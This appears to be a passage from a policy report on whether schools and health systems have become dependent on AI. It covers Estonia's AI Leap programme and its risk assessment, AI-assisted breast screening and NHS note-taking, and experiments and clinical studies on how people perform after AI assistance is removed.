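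### Expansion before the results

The University of Tartu is running a randomised trial of the app with Stanford University and OpenAI. Apolitical and GovInsider expected findings in 2026. Visak's more recent timetable puts interim results in the 2026/27 school year and full impact results in 2027/28.

The programme has since expanded to vocational schools and a new year group of upper secondary students, and Visak's plan for 2026/27 covers 38,000 students and 3,000 teachers. The programme also provides tools and training for up to 15,000 teachers in basic schools, which take children to about age sixteen. Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) reports that pupils in those schools do not yet have access to the app, and some people there think this is too cautious.

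Estonia has thus chosen to adopt AI before learning how well it works. That was a reasonable choice in the earlier example of a ministry weighing its options, as long as the ministry kept a fallback, and Estonia has kept its teachers. The expansion will still make it more awkward to act on a disappointing result. The full results will arrive during the year that Visak's timetable sets aside for building the programme's methods into the national school system.

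The trial may also have trouble showing whether AI helps students at all, because nine in ten already use it and researchers cannot easily find a comparison group that doesn't. They can more realistically learn whether students do better with the app than with the chatbots they would otherwise use, which is the choice the ministry faces.

In e-Estonia's *AI Leap 2025 Estonia sets AI standard in education*, the organisers of AI Leap see no reason to plan more than about three years ahead and expect the programme to have ended within twenty years. They point out that its predecessor, Tiger Leap, also ended long ago and that its impact remains. Estonian schools kept their computers after Tiger Leap closed, so an end date offers little protection against dependence.

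### Twelve risks, one of them the alternative

The foundation commissioned the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics to assess the programme's risks. TI-Hüpe's *AI Leap Risk Assessment* summarises the work, which ran from 22 January to 30 June 2026. Margit Sutrop, a professor of practical philosophy, and Katrin Laas-Mikko, a specialist in AI ethics, led a team that included two researchers from the technology company Cybernetica, a media scholar and a policy officer from the European Commission's AI Office.

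The team read the programme's documents and interviewed key people in it. For each risk, they considered possible causes and consequences, then listed existing and additional safeguards and who should be responsible for them. The result is a structured expert judgement. It does not measure how likely the harms are, and the summary stresses that they will not necessarily happen.

| Area | Risks |
|---|---|
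| Education | The app may serve the goals of Estonian education poorly; undermine honest learning and assessment; weaken the teacher's leadership; tire teachers of change; leave schools with legal duties they lack the means to meet |
| Society | The app may neglect Estonian language and culture; carry values that conflict with those of the state; draw students away from other people |
| Technology and governance | Data may leak; a supplier may raise its price; the service may fail; a home-built app may be worse than a foreign one |

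The team worries that a supplier of the service or its infrastructure might raise its price until the app became a burden on the state budget. A price rise would cost the state more as the programme grows. If each new participant cost as much as those in the pilot year, another 38,000 students and 3,000 teachers would add about €6.6 million a year. That estimate is probably too high, since part of the pilot budget paid for developing an app that already exists. Even without a price rise, the ministry's share of the same programme would go from €2 million to €4 million if the private partners left after the pilot year.

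If a service behind the app failed, it could disrupt education. At present the disruption would be slight, for the reasons already given. It would be more serious if teachers had arranged coursework or assessment around the app and it failed in the weeks before a deadline. Having a second supplier reduces this risk, and Visak lists learning apps based on both ChatGPT and Gemini, but a school with no internet connection could use neither.

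The assessment also considers "value drift", in which an app controlled by an outside company passes on values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. This is harder to notice than a price rise or a failure because the app keeps working. A company might update its model for customers everywhere, and answers about Estonian history or family life could shift a little without anyone in Estonia having asked for the change. The language institute could detect some of these shifts by repeating its comparisons after each update. Estonian has only about a million speakers, so the country cannot expect a global company to run such checks.

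An app built with Estonian skills on Estonian infrastructure would reduce all of these risks. But the team also lists this option as a risk, because the app might be a worse tutor than one that uses a foreign cloud service. It might also be less secure, so students' conversations could leak.

A backup for ChatGPT would be easier to build than a replacement, though. An open-weight model running on Estonian computers would not need to match ChatGPT if it were used only during interruptions. Schools may not need even that, since teachers could use textbooks while the AI tutor was unavailable. The case for a domestic model is stronger if the state wants permanent control over what the app teaches.

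None of the twelve headings covers teachers who lose, or never gain, the ability to teach without AI. The closest are the weakening of the teacher's leadership and fatigue from constant change. Yet teachers who can work unaided keep the restoration time short. The foundation could cheaply add this to its surveys, for instance by asking new teachers when they last planned a week of lessons without AI.

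The team's central conclusion is that AI can strengthen Estonian education only if educational goals guide the technology, and its first recommendation is to evaluate AI Leap against those goals. The foundation's press release, published in Õpetajate Leht as *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (2026), describes safeguards already in progress, including teaching principles for the app, training and subject materials for teachers, and the checks on Estonian language and culture. The release lists rising costs, interruptions and dependence on outside providers among the risks, but the safeguards it describes all concern teaching and language.

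### OpenAI's Education for Countries

Estonia is also a founding member of Education for Countries, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 with Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, the United Arab Emirates and Italy's conference of university rectors (OpenAI, 2026). Singapore joined in May. Members get ChatGPT Edu, related tools, certificates and staff training, and can take part in research on learning. Access usually starts with teachers, and secondary school students join through small pilots.

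OpenAI says it aims to embed AI tools, training and research "into the core infrastructure of schools and universities", which it presents as a way for education to keep up with a changing job market. It may do that, but embedding a technology this deeply also makes it hard to remove.

The certificates could work like the typists' training in David's account of QWERTY, since a teacher with a ChatGPT-based certificate might prefer a school that uses ChatGPT. The effect is probably weaker here, because people operate chatbots in ordinary language and most of what they learn on one will work on another. Classroom tools that teachers build on OpenAI's software may tie schools to the company more closely than the certificates do. At a hackathon in Estonia, about 30 teams worked with OpenAI's mentors to build such tools, including one that gives feedback on mathematics. Moving these tools to another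 company's model would take some work, though AI can now do much of it.

OpenAI supplies the product, helps to study its effects and provides a set of measurements for doing so. Researchers need its cooperation to study how students use the app, and OpenAI has committed to publishing the Estonian findings. But a supplier has little reason to measure how well schools manage after its product is withdrawn, so a ministry that wants this measured would have to ask for it.

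El Salvador has chosen another supplier, Elon Musk's company xAI, which in December 2025 announced a plan to bring its chatbot Grok to more than a million pupils in over 5,000 public schools within two years.

| Country | What the supplier reports | What it reveals about dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | ChatGPT Edu "reaches" over 20,000 students | Little dependence: 5,705 students used it in May, and schools taught a term without it |
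| Jordan | Over 1 million students and 100,000 teachers have used an AI assistant called Siraj | Shows wide contact, but not how often or for what |
| Kazakhstan | 84,000 educators trained; 44,000 active ones sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month | Light use, at about 34 prompts each in a month |
| Slovakia | In an early university survey, over 90% of educators reported higher productivity, saving about 5 hours a week | Would matter if universities cut staff to match |
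| Greece | A programme for new AI companies chose 21 from 240 applicants | Nothing, since the figure concerns companies |
| United Arab Emirates | Membership only | Nothing |
| El Salvador | A plan for over 1 million pupils | Nothing yet, since a plan is not a record of use |

OpenAI's two announcements give no prices, contract lengths or exit terms. They also don't mention any teaching post, course or textbook that a country gave up to make room for AI. They describe AI as an addition, as AI Leap's own records do.

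A team at Slovakia's education ministry used OpenAI's agents to draft new professional standards for teachers, and OpenAI reports that this cut months of work to hours. A ministry that did all its drafting this way could lose the people who know how to write such standards, even if no classroom in the country used AI. It would also rely on a supplier's product to help define what a good teacher is.

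None of these records documents a national school system that cannot teach without AI, and Estonia's records are fairly good evidence that its schools can. The figures from the other countries cannot settle the question, because counts of accounts or prompts show how many people have tried a product, while the restoration-time test depends on who could take over if the product stopped working. To find out, a ministry would need to count the lessons in which no adult present could teach the subject, and track whether it was still filling its teacher-training places.

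## National health systems: where AI has changed staffing and routine care

Estonian schools added AI to what teachers already did, while some hospitals now use AI for work that doctors used to do. Dependence begins when managers make plans that rely on the AI. They might leave a retiring radiologist's post empty, train fewer successors, or invite more patients than their staff could handle alone.

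A few breast screening programmes already use AI for part of the mammogram reading, and some of them started before the first randomised results on breast screening appeared. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomised trials.

### Replacing the second reader

Breast screening programmes take X-ray images (mammograms) of women who have no symptoms. In most European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, although very few show any sign of cancer. The second reading catches some cancers that the first missed, but it doubles the work.

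The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify the mammograms that need only one reader. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software sorted mammograms by risk, and one radiologist read the lower-risk ones while two read the higher-risk ones. The software also helped radiologists spot suspicious areas.

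Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the group without AI (61,248 versus 109,692). They also found more cancers in the AI group. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, reports 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without.

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have harmed the woman. So the trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group screened without AI. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. But the researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher with AI, so the result met their standard. Screening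 with AI also caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not increase false alarms.

The trial's results are good evidence for using AI in breast screening, and they give managers a defensible reason to employ fewer readers. If a programme cut its readers by 44%, the remaining staff would have to read 79% more to return to double reading. The trial compared AI with radiologists who had spent their careers reading without it, so it could not show how well they would read alone after ten years with AI. Polish doctors who got used to AI in colonoscopy did worse when they no longer had it.

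### Hospitals that now use fewer readings

In June 2023, Capio Sankt Göran, a hospital in Stockholm, began using AI in place of one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram. Its radiologists had been working evenings and weekends to clear a backlog, according to Nicholls in *One AI, one radiologist*. Before the change, the hospital ran a trial with 55,581 women. Two radiologists found 250 cancers, one radiologist with AI found 261, and AI alone found 246. The hospital has since cleared the backlog, and its radiologists no longer read mammograms out of hours.

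The region around Copenhagen has used AI in breast cancer screening since November 2021. Vejborg (2026) describes the arrangement in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region*. AI is the first reader of low-risk mammograms and a radiologist is the second. Two radiologists still read each of the others, and a radiologist always makes the final decision. About two thirds of mammograms are classed as low-risk, so the arrangement cuts the radiologists' reading by a third.

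*Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, by Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, compared Copenhagen women screened before and after screening began using AI. The share found to have cancer rose from 0.70% to 0.82%. The share recalled for more tests fell from 3.1% to 2.5%, but AI may not be the reason, because Vejborg's figures show that the rate was also 2.5% in the previous screening round. In February 2026 Vejborg was still waiting for data on interval cancers.

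In Värmland, a rural Swedish region, only one radiologist has read each low-risk mammogram since 2022, according to *AI frees up valuable time for radiologists in a Swedish healthcare region*, published by the region's software supplier, Sectra. In Australia, New South Wales first used machine reading for selected mammograms from women in their fifties. The headline of the NSW Government's *BreastScreen NSW expands machine reading to all women* is misleading because the expansion covers only women attending for the first time. For these women, software replaces one of the two initial radiologists, according to Rough (2026) in *Mammogram-reading software to fill holes left by looming radiologist shortage*.

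| Programme | Who reads mammograms | Extra human reading needed to restore double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Capio Sankt Göran, Stockholm | AI and one radiologist | 100% |
| Copenhagen region | AI and one radiologist for two thirds; two radiologists for the rest | 50% |
| New South Wales, first-time attenders | AI and one radiologist | 100% for this group |
| A programme that copied MASAI | One or two radiologists, depending on risk | 79% |
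| Germany | Two radiologists, in some places with AI as well | None |

All of these programmes could stay open if their AI stopped tomorrow. A radiologist still reads every mammogram, so screening could continue with one reader, though it would miss some cancers that a second reader would have caught. A programme therefore counts as dependent on AI if its minimum service is two readers, but not if it is one.

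Even if the minimum is two readings, the missing labour is smaller than the percentages suggest. The Stockholm hospital invites 80,000 women a year, and 75% to 80% of them attend. Vejborg estimates that one reading takes one to three minutes. At that speed, the second reading takes 1,000 to 3,200 hours a year, or at most about two full-time jobs. The hospital could probably cover that for a while with evening and weekend work, as it did before.

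Screening can wait longer than emergency care. A programme with half the readers it needs could invite women half as often until it found more, so a two-year round would take four years. Some cancers would grow in the meantime, but managers would have months to hire or borrow staff, whereas a hospital with no reader at night has only hours.

If a programme keeps all its radiologists after adopting AI, each of them reads fewer mammograms and gets less practice. It can keep each radiologist in practice by employing fewer of them, but then it has fewer people to call on when the AI fails. Managers could ease the problem by having radiologists read some mammograms twice without AI, though this would reduce the saving.

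Letting AI read alone would be a much larger step, and Nicholls reports that the Stockholm hospital is now looking into it. In the hospital's trial, AI alone found almost as many cancers as two radiologists and recalled about half as many women. A programme that worked this way could lose the single human reader who makes the present arrangement easy to reverse.

Radiologists in Copenhagen who read the low-risk screenings found 14 cancers among 53,438 of them up to the end of 2022, or about one in 3,800. All 14 were new or had changed since the woman's last mammogram, which the radiologists could see and the AI could not. A health service might reasonably decide that so few cancers do not justify so many hours of reading, particularly if better software can compare the images. It would then need a plan for who reads mammograms when the software is down.

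### National programmes have moved more slowly

Regions, an Australian state and single hospitals have cut readings in their screening programmes, but no national programme is known to have done so nationwide. In Germany, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the use of AI in a programme that requires readings by two independent radiologists. In southern Sweden, where MASAI took place, two radiologists still read each ordinary screening mammogram in September 2024, according to Region Skåne (2024).

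England has only begun to trial AI in breast cancer screening. 张 (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes the November 2026 launch of the trial, called EDITH. The trial will involve nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites, and at least one radiologist will read every mammogram. The NHS will change its screening only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as the present method. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the trial will run for three years, so English breast screening is unlikely to depend on AI before 2030.

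Even if the trial succeeds, the saving will be modest. About 2.1 million women in the UK have a mammogram each year. At the Danish reading speed, removing one of the two readings of each mammogram would save 35,000 to 105,000 hours, or roughly 20 to 70 full-time jobs before allowing for breaks and discussion of difficult cases. British radiology departments are short of far more consultants than that. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomes the trial but warns that it will not remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

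Ireland is at an earlier stage. The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State’s breast cancer screening* (2026) reported in October that the health service was "exploring" AI because of rising demand and a shortage of radiographers. Radiographers take the images and radiologists interpret them, so software that reads mammograms would do little to ease that shortage.

A screening programme can also become dependent on AI by growing. The Valencian Community in Spain has chosen AI software for its breast screening and wants to raise the number of women screened from 250,000 to 400,000 a year, according to AuntMinnie's *Spain’s Valencian Community selects Lunit AI software for breast screening program*. The article does not say that AI will replace a reader, but if it replaced one of two radiologists reading each mammogram, the region could screen 60% more women with fewer human readings,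 400,000 a year instead of 500,000.

If the AI then stopped, double reading for everyone would take 800,000 readings, far more than the region's radiologists had ever done. They might be unable to keep up even if they were all still in their posts and as skilled as before. The region could go back to inviting 250,000 women, but it would have to tell the other 150,000 that their screening had stopped. Few politicians would want to do that, even though those women had no screening a few years earlier.

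### What England plans to do with the time AI saves

NHS doctors use AI to write their notes. The software, which NHS England calls ambient voice technology, listens to a consultation and drafts the record for the doctor to check. Great Ormond Street Hospital led a trial of the software at several London sites with more than 7,000 patients. Doctors in the trial spent almost a quarter more time directly with patients, and emergency departments saw 13.4% more patients per shift.

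If the note-taking software stopped working, doctors would type their notes, as most did until recently. The NHS can also choose among many suppliers. It would be harder to handle the extra patients that the software lets doctors see. An emergency department that saw 300 patients a day before adopting the software would see about 340 with it. If managers planned on 340 and the software failed, 40 people a day would be left waiting. If managers had kept the target at 300 and let doctors finish on time, a failure would only make doctors work late on some evenings.

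The 2023 NHS workforce plan assumed that staff would become 1.5% to 2% more productive each year, partly through technology. The government's ten-year health plan of July 2025 projected fewer staff in 2035 than the earlier plan had, and aimed to make the NHS the most AI-enabled health system in the world. If productivity grows by 2% a year, each member of staff will do 22% more work after ten years. If it does not grow, a service that set its staffing by expecting 2% annual growth will be able to do 18% less work than planned.

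Ministers expected this growth to come partly from AI and partly from moving care out of hospitals and giving some doctors' tasks to other staff, so it is impossible to say how many posts were to be replaced by AI under the plans. Most radiology departments that use AI to interpret images have yet to see any saving, so some of what ministers expected may never happen. The NHS would then be short of staff even if its AI never failed, and training more doctors would be slow.

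*The AI frenzy in healthcare* (Lund, 2026) describes similarly high expectations of AI in Sweden, along with a shrinking share of people of working age and an existing shortage of health staff. A minister who can't find enough nurses would understandably rather believe that technology will reduce the number needed, and this may turn out to be right. It would still be safer to cut training places only after AI has saved staff time.

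The NHS Federated Data Platform often comes up in the same debate, but it is mainly data software that brings together a hospital's information on waiting lists, operating theatres and beds. A group led by the American company Palantir won the contract in November 2023. The contract is worth up to £330 million over seven years, and the NHS can first leave it in early 2027. A hospital that lost the platform would have to schedule operations with older systems and spreadsheets, but its surgeons could operate as well as before and its radiologists would read as many scans.

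The danger with the platform is therefore supplier lock-in. This grows as more hospitals connect, so a right to leave in 2027 is probably worth more than one in 2030. France has shown that a state can change suppliers, though slowly. Leistner (2026), in *France moves public health data from Microsoft to French cloud provider*, reported that the French health data platform would move from Microsoft to the French company Scaleway after several years of controversy. However, that decision concerned where a country keeps its data, and would not have helped a hospital with too few doctors.

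### Clinics that never had a doctor

In much of the world, AI may be the first thing to provide a service, because nobody did the work before or far too few people did. The discussion so far has assumed that people once did it.

Penda Health runs private clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have less training than doctors. In 2025 Penda and OpenAI tested an AI system that checks a clinician's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records judged that clinicians with AI made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. Patients reported similar recoveries whether or not their clinician had AI, so the study did not establish that reducing these errors made people healthier.

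The AI at Penda checks clinicians' work as a senior doctor would, a role that such clinics can rarely afford to fill. If it stopped tomorrow, the clinics would open as usual, but their clinicians would make more mistakes than they do with it, though possibly fewer than before they had it. Over the course of the study, clinicians with AI began to set off fewer serious warnings, which suggests that they were learning from the warnings rather than losing skills. However, the study lasted only a few months, and OpenAI was studying its own product.

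In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon1000, a $50 million programme that aims to bring AI to 1,000 primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028, starting in Rwanda. Most of this is still a plan. Sub-Saharan Africa is short of nearly 6 million health workers, and Bill Gates wrote that at the present pace Rwanda would need 180 years to close its gap. Suppliers can also fail. Babylon, a British company that ran a digital health service in Rwanda, collapsed in 2023.

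President Nayib Bukele launched El Salvador's public telemedicine service, DoctorSV, with Google in November 2025. Patients speak to a doctor by video while AI assists with the consultation, and the state pays for tests and medicines. Without the AI, the doctors could still take calls, though presumably fewer. The country would become more vulnerable to losing the AI if it closed ordinary clinics because their patients had moved to the app.

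In a village where the nearest nurse is a day's walk away, a community health worker with a few weeks' training might start using AI on a phone to recognise pneumonia in children and choose the right antibiotic. If the AI stopped working after five years, nobody would have lost a skill, because nobody in the village had ever known how to diagnose pneumonia. If nothing else had changed, the village would have the same care as before the AI, and the children treated in those five years would still have benefited.

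The village ends up worse off only if other things changed in the meantime. For example, the ministry might have moved the distant nurse to a town or cancelled plans for a clinic, or parents might no longer know which signs mean they should start walking. A ministry can prevent most of these losses fairly cheaply by keeping the nurse's post and continuing to teach parents the danger signs.

If a district that never had doctors lost access to AI, it would have to build a medical profession for the first time. That could take generations and would require much more than retraining a deskilled radiologist. Once the government counts AI-supported care as part of the minimum service, the district's dependence becomes irreversible in practice almost from the first day.

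A second AI model is also worth more here than in England, because it may be the only fallback the village can get within the next decade.

### What a health ministry can run for itself

In an online discussion on 3 October 2026, AI and health specialists considered, among other subjects, whether a ministry could provide that second model. In *You cannot download a data centre* (2026), Reda Sadki of the Geneva Learning Foundation divides a country's sovereignty over AI into three abilities: to choose a system, to leave it and to judge whether it works. Sadki thinks that most developing countries cannot hope to own the necessary hardware, but that they can still control the models because models can be downloaded.

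No supplier can withdraw a ministry's copy of an open-weight model, but the ministry still needs somewhere to run it. A small model can run on a good laptop in the clinic, which would also help where the internet is unreliable. The largest models need rented computers, and the owner of those computers can raise the price or end the contract. For a rural clinic, the best plan may be to use a company's stronger model in normal times and keep a weaker one on a laptop for interruptions.

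A country can prepare to leave an AI supplier without owning a data centre or much other infrastructure. It needs to keep patient records in a format that other software can read and to try the replacement on real work before an emergency. Health workers should also know how to switch to it.

The countries that need medical AI most have the hardest time judging its advice, because they have too few clinicians who know what good care looks like. A ministry that cannot put a doctor in every village could still employ a few dozen to check samples of the AI's advice and test each new version against local diseases and drug supplies. Sadki's first recommendation is to invest in "the layer nobody can sell you", meaning the country's own workforce and what it knows. A government that closed its medical school because of AI would lose the people best able to recognize the AI's mistakes.

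Sadki also advises governments to pay for completed work and to measure the cost of each successful task, which should protect them from buying software that nobody uses. But a ministry would have to budget separately for a fallback, because a spare model normally completes no tasks.

### Does any national health system depend on AI?

By the strict definition, no national health system is known to depend on AI in late 2026. If AI became unavailable tomorrow, staff at some hospitals would have to work much more overtime, and some patients would get worse care. But radiologists still read the mammograms in the programmes that have gone furthest in using AI, NHS doctors can write their own notes, and the clinics in Nairobi would stay open. Hospitals are disrupted far more when all their computers fail, mainly because they lose patient records and test results, which few of them need AI to produce.

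A single service could become irreversibly dependent on AI much sooner than a whole country. A breast screening programme would reach that point if AI read most mammograms alone and no radiologists were ready to take over, or if the programme grew well beyond what its human readers could manage. A remote district could reach it by using AI as its only clinician. National figures on how many hospitals use AI might not show either change.

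If EDITH succeeds, England will have to decide what to do with the time it saves radiologists. They could use it to see women whose mammograms look suspicious, as the Stockholm radiologists now do, which would help patients and keep the mammogram readers on staff. The Treasury might prefer to fund fewer posts. Radiologists would use the software the same way in either case, but only cutting posts would make it hard to do without.

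## Experiments and clinical studies of performance once AI is taken away

People can take over when AI is unavailable only if they can still do the job unaided. Researchers have tested this by giving people AI for a while, taking it away and comparing them with people who never had it. Most of these experiments involved students and lasted between a few minutes and a few weeks. The results seem to depend heavily on how people used the AI.

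### Practising maths with GPT-4

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports the best-known experiment, which took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. The researchers divided about fifty classes, with nearly 1,000 students in total, into three groups for four 90-minute maths sessions.

In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised problems, and then they took a closed-book exam on very similar ones without AI. The groups differed only in the help they had while practising. One group had textbooks and notes. Another also had "GPT Base", a chat window that worked much like ChatGPT and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third group had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model with instructions to give hints but not the answer. Teachers had also given it correct solutions and a list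 of common mistakes.

| Help during practice | Practice score out of 100 | Exam score out of 100, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 (48% higher) | 26.7 (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 (127% higher) | 31.7 (about the same) |

The data are consistent with GPT Base lowering exam scores by anywhere from about 3% to 30%. For GPT Tutor, the range is from about 9% lower to 7% higher, so the tutor removed most or all of the harm. But it did not raise exam scores, even though it more than doubled practice scores.

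When Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base, which ran on GPT-4, for the answers to these problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Its reasoning errors lowered students' practice scores, but there was no sign that they also lowered scores on the matching exam questions, as they would have if students had learned the wrong method. Students most often just asked for the answer, so they were probably copying without learning any method. Those who had used GPT Base did not realize they had learned less.

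These students learned less from their practice than they would have with a textbook, but they probably did not lose anything they already knew. This is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling. The exam came straight after the practice, so the experiment cannot show whether the gap lasted.

GPT-4 is more than three years old, and a current model would get nearly all of these problems right. That could make copying more tempting, because students who copy would get full marks for practice, but better explanations could also help students who read them. The model's age may matter less than expected. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pooled earlier studies, found no reliable difference in results between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, or between shorter and longer periods of use.

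### Newer models and longer trials

To prevent wrong answers from the AI, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, used GPT-5 and gave it the solution to every problem in advance. In their second experiment, 585 American adults worked through fraction problems for about 15 minutes, with or without AI. Both groups then had to solve three more problems without it. People who had used AI solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for those who had never had it.

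The loss was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less inclined to make an effort anyway, although both groups had scored about the same on a test beforehand.

The first experiment found a much larger gap, 57% against 74%, but that comparison was less fair because Liu and colleagues excluded people who did badly early on, and AI had probably helped some weak participants to stay in. In both experiments, participants were paid the same however many problems they solved, and they could skip any problem. Some of the drop may therefore reflect lost patience, which people might recover quickly if a grade or a patient's health depended on their work.

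Other researchers have found that students learn more with AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some were allowed to use AI, and nearly all who did chose ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed AI scored about 63%, compared with 56% for the others. A week later the scores were 54% and 50%, a difference that could be due to chance.

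Students who had ChatGPT write their essays handed in much better essays than the group without AI. A week later, when they wrote without AI, they did slightly worse than that group. This fits the Turkish result, but only 9% of AI users, probably fewer than ten people, had ChatGPT do the writing.

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other trials in which students took a test without AI. On average, earlier access to AI raised scores by 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The Turkish experiment is one of the 14, and its plain chatbot had the worst result among them. The average covers many kinds of AI, including tutors with special instructions, so it does not predict what happens when a school simply lets students use a chatbot.

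A longer trial, Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), covered 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. Teachers in the AI group were asked to use Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini, in half their weekly lessons for eight weeks. Their pupils scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a final test taken without AI. Google was studying its own product, but it had registered its plans in advance. Teachers stayed in the classroom, so the trial tested AI as an addition to them.

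Two trials from September 2026 also favour AI tutors, though both have limitations. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring among 2,383 students taking practice tests for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains, but the researchers counted any difference within 0.25 standard deviations as equivalent, a margin larger than the average effect of AI in the 14 pooled trials. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a gain of 0.33 standard deviations for English pupils who revised science with an AI tutor called Medly. However, 31% of pupils never took the final test, and more dropped out of the group without Medly.

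*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined students who decided for themselves how to use AI, drawing on millions of interactions with a commercial maths platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. It compared problems that AI could solve more or less easily, and supervised work with unsupervised work. It concluded that AI had reduced both the time students spent on problems and how much they learned from them. The students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so other changes could have contributed, but the study covers ordinary use over a far longer period than any of the experiments.

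Trials of well-designed tutors probably show what happens when students use AI as their teachers would like. Ordinary use differs, and this matters for a country like Estonia, where students find the national app slower than a free chatbot.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether this rate fell in examinations done without AI after doctors had become used to it.

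In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the software was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. Nineteen doctors carried out these examinations on 1,443 patients.

| Examinations without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
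|---|---|---|
| Patients | 795 | 648 |
| Patients with at least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |
| Advanced adenomas found per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Patients with cancer found | 6 | 8 |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Even a fall of 1.6 points would mean that about one patient in 60 went home with an adenoma that the doctor would previously have found. Doctors showed no sign of missing more of the advanced adenomas, which are the most dangerous, but the numbers are too small to rule this out.

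The study is observational because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. All the centres introduced it within a few weeks of each other, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the drop. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the centres used the free time to see patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in comments published by the Science Media Centre (2025) that this increase in workload might have caused the drop.

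Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each examination took, and hurried doctors might well find fewer adenomas. The later patients were also slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not fully adjust for why patients had come, which was unknown for more than a third of them.

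Chance may also have exaggerated the drop. It was largest at the centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, and unusually high rates tend to fall even if nothing else changes.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients examined with AI, less than the 28.4% they had found unaided before AI arrived. Since AI usually raises detection rates in trials, something may have lowered detection whether or not AI was used, such as the workload or the mix of patients. Doctors may also have begun to look less carefully even when the AI was on. The study cannot separate these explanations.

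Even if AI caused the whole drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were switching between days with and without AI, and may have paid less attention out of habit. Budzyń and colleagues mention an earlier mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected computer support. Attention might recover within days of removing the AI, while a lost skill would take longer.

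The clinicians in Nairobi, by contrast, seemed to learn from their AI. It commented on decisions they had already made, whereas the Polish software pointed to adenomas while doctors were still looking. That difference in design may matter as much for doctors as the difference between getting hints and getting answers did for the Turkish students.

### Trainees

The Polish doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their results therefore provide no evidence about people who learn the job with AI from the start.

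Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, treat this as a separate danger, which they call "upskilling inhibition". Some writers in their review expect AI to erode doctors' judgement, while others compare it to the stethoscope, a tool that made doctors more capable. The psychologist Gary Klein goes furthest, warning of an irreversible loss of know-how as skills go unused.

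There is little evidence for these claims. Of the 22 papers in the systematic part of the review, six report interviews about people's attitudes and expectations, and the other 16 are reviews, essays or opinion pieces. None measured experimentally how well doctors worked after losing AI. Natali and colleagues acknowledge that conclusive evidence is limited.

Monteith, Glenn and colleagues (2026) claim in *Artificial intelligence and deskilling in medicine* that younger doctors are at greater risk and that skill decay may begin quickly. They present no new data. For the second claim, they cite a web article and a preprint about people's mistaken beliefs about skill decay. The Polish results are compatible with a quick decline, but they come from very experienced doctors, so they cannot support the claim about younger ones.

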